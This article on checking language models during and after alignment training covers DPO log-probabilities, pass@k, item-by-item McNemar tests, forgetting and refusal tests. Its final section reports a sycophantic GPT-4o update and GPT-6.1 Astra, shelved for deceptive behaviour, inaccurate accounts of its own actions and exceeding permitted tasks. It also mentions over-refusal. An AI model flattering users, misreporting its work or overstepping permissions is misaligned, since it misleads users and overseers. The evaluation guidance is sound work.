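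Kang and colleagues also didn't test the predictors on Qwen3-4B, where they would have been most useful. Repeating SFT made that model's final score worse even as its SFT score rose well above the base model's. But its final scores differed so little between recipes that Kang and colleagues treated the results as illustrations and calculated no correlations. The correlations in the table compare versions of a single starting model, so they don't show that pass@64 can be used to choose between base models. The experiments covered only mathematics and GRPO, leaving code and DPO for later work.

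### What to watch during the run

For DPO, the most informative number is the log-probability of the chosen answers, recorded separately from that of the rejected ones, because the training loss can improve even while the chosen answers become less likely. The software already computes both log-probabilities for every batch, and computing them on a few hundred held-out pairs takes little extra compute.

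A fall in the chosen answers' log-probability is worth checking before stopping the run, since the probability may have moved to equally good programs. The check is to generate new answers to some of the same prompts and run the tests on them. If pass@1 has not fallen, the shift was probably harmless.

Answer length can give an early warning during reinforcement learning, but longer answers aren't necessarily bad. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen improved as its answers grew longer. It therefore helps to record the length of correct answers separately, along with the share of all answers that reach the length limit. If that share rises but held-out accuracy doesn't, the model is probably padding its answers.

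Repetition is easy to measure as the share of ten-token sequences in an answer that appeared earlier in it. Working code also repeats itself, especially in lists of test cases, so the aligned model's rate should be compared with the starting model's on the same prompts. This test catches loops, but not fluent wrong answers that don't repeat themselves.

Developers can also measure pass@1 and pass@64 on a fixed set of problems. According to *What Broke & Why*, a rise in pass@1 with a fall in pass@64 means that the model uses its most likely approach more often and no longer produces unlikely ones that sometimes succeed. That may be a good trade if users will see a single answer, but it is a loss for a product that generates many programs and runs tests to choose one. The developer should decide before the run which score matters, because afterward it is tempting to quote whichever one went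 up.

The training reward can't replace these checks, because it looked nearly the same in a successful run and a failed run of Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

### Comparing the two models item by item

Once alignment is finished, the starting model and the aligned model should answer the same problems, and the developer should list which ones were lost and which gained. Suppose a model solved 100 HumanEval problems before alignment and 95 after, losing 12 and gaining 7. If alignment made no real difference, each of the 19 changed problems was equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7, in either direction, is

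p = 2 × [C(19, 12) + C(19, 13) + … + C(19, 19)] / 2^19 = 2 × 94,184 / 524,288 = 0.36

A drop of five problems is therefore weak evidence of degradation in this case. If the model had lost five problems and gained none, the same net drop would be more suspicious (p = 0.06). With 12 lost and 2 gained, p would be 0.013. These p-values come from the exact form of McNemar's test, which takes seconds to run once the individual results are saved.

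A high p-value doesn't show that the model is unharmed, because HumanEval is too small to reliably detect modest losses. If alignment causes the model to lose and gain problems at the rates in the example, a test would need about 980 problems, six times as many as HumanEval has, to detect the loss four times out of five. Running more benchmarks helps, but each adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests and a cutoff of 0.05, about one will look significant even if nothing has changed.

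Sampling also causes changes. A problem that a model solves half the time will look like a loss in a quarter of comparisons, even between two runs of the same model. Running the starting model twice shows how many changes to expect from sampling alone. Harmon and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement with several random seeds.

On multiple-choice questions, guessing adds further changes. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck as

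(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a is the accuracy before training, b the accuracy after it, and k the number of options. With four options, if accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, this comes to 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%. If 10% of the questions went from right to wrong, about 8% were really forgotten. Harmon and colleagues give the same example but arrive at about 6%, which doesn't follow from their formula.

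The most a model can forget is (ka − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of answer options and a is the model's accuracy before alignment. A model that scores 30% on four-option questions gets only about 7% right without guessing, so it can't forget more than that. A harmful alignment recipe can therefore look safe when it is tested on a model with a low starting score.

### Skills the training didn't cover

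The item-by-item comparison should include subjects unrelated to the alignment data. Harmon and colleagues divided 12 public benchmarks into nearly 100 subjects in nine groups. They call forgetting of 10% to 20% moderate. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with peaks in culture and general knowledge. Reasoning training from a base model usually caused little forgetting, but the level was moderate in knowledge and high in culture. A team that tests only code and mathematics would miss the areas with the largest losses.

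The losses in the study were much smaller than earlier research on training models on one task after another had suggested, which is somewhat reassuring about common training pipelines. Larger models also tended to forget less.

SFT may need more checking than reinforcement learning. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, SFT on mathematics lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting with both methods, but they compared released models whose training also differed in other ways.

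When a model fails an item it used to answer correctly, the developer should read the answer before concluding that the model forgot something. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct appeared to forget across many subjects, mostly because it didn't follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Coder models had a similar problem with ordinary questions. Asked who the president was, one might answer and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt reduced the problem. Rerunning the failed items with such examples takes little compute and helps distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model still has but no longer gives in the expected form. Users would notice either problem, but the second should be easier to fix.

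If the loss is real, merging the model with an earlier checkpoint by averaging their weights may not repair it. Merging repaired SmolLM3's loss on long inputs, but Harmon and colleagues didn't find it reliable in general.

Testing refusals requires two sets of prompts, one harmful and one that only looks harmful. A model that refuses too much, like CodeLlama-70B, would get an excellent score on the harmful set, and the other set wouldn't reveal a loss of refusals like the one Razin and colleagues saw in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Developers should also run both sets on the starting model, since some base models refuse requests even before alignment.

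The list of skills to test should also reflect how people will use the model. A model for a code editor needs tests of filling gaps in the middle of a file, and a model for work on large projects needs tests with long inputs. No general benchmark suite covers every skill, and a loss in an untested skill will reach users.

### One failure missed and one caught

OpenAI missed such a failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. In May, OpenAI said that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

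OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, among them a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, so such a reward can favor flattery. The cause was therefore probably in the alignment stage, and OpenAI didn't blame the base model in its account.

In September 2026, OpenAI caught a different failure before release, when internal tests found more deceptive behavior in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor. It shelved the model, which it had planned to launch in October, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

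According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. A release decision based only on completed tasks would therefore have favored it. But an agent trained to push past obstacles may also treat a missing permission as an obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the balance between finishing tasks and respecting permissions difficult.

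The contrast supports testing for specific behaviors, but two cases can't show how often such tests work. OpenAI also had some warning from its expert testers in 2025 but released the update anyway, whereas in 2026 it acted on the results.

Neither case is evidence that the base model was at fault. OpenAI didn't name a cause when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will look for the root cause, reward the correct behavior in further reinforcement learning, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI therefore seems to expect that different alignment can fix the problem. But a new base model is expensive, so OpenAI might keep this one even if it had contributed to the problem.
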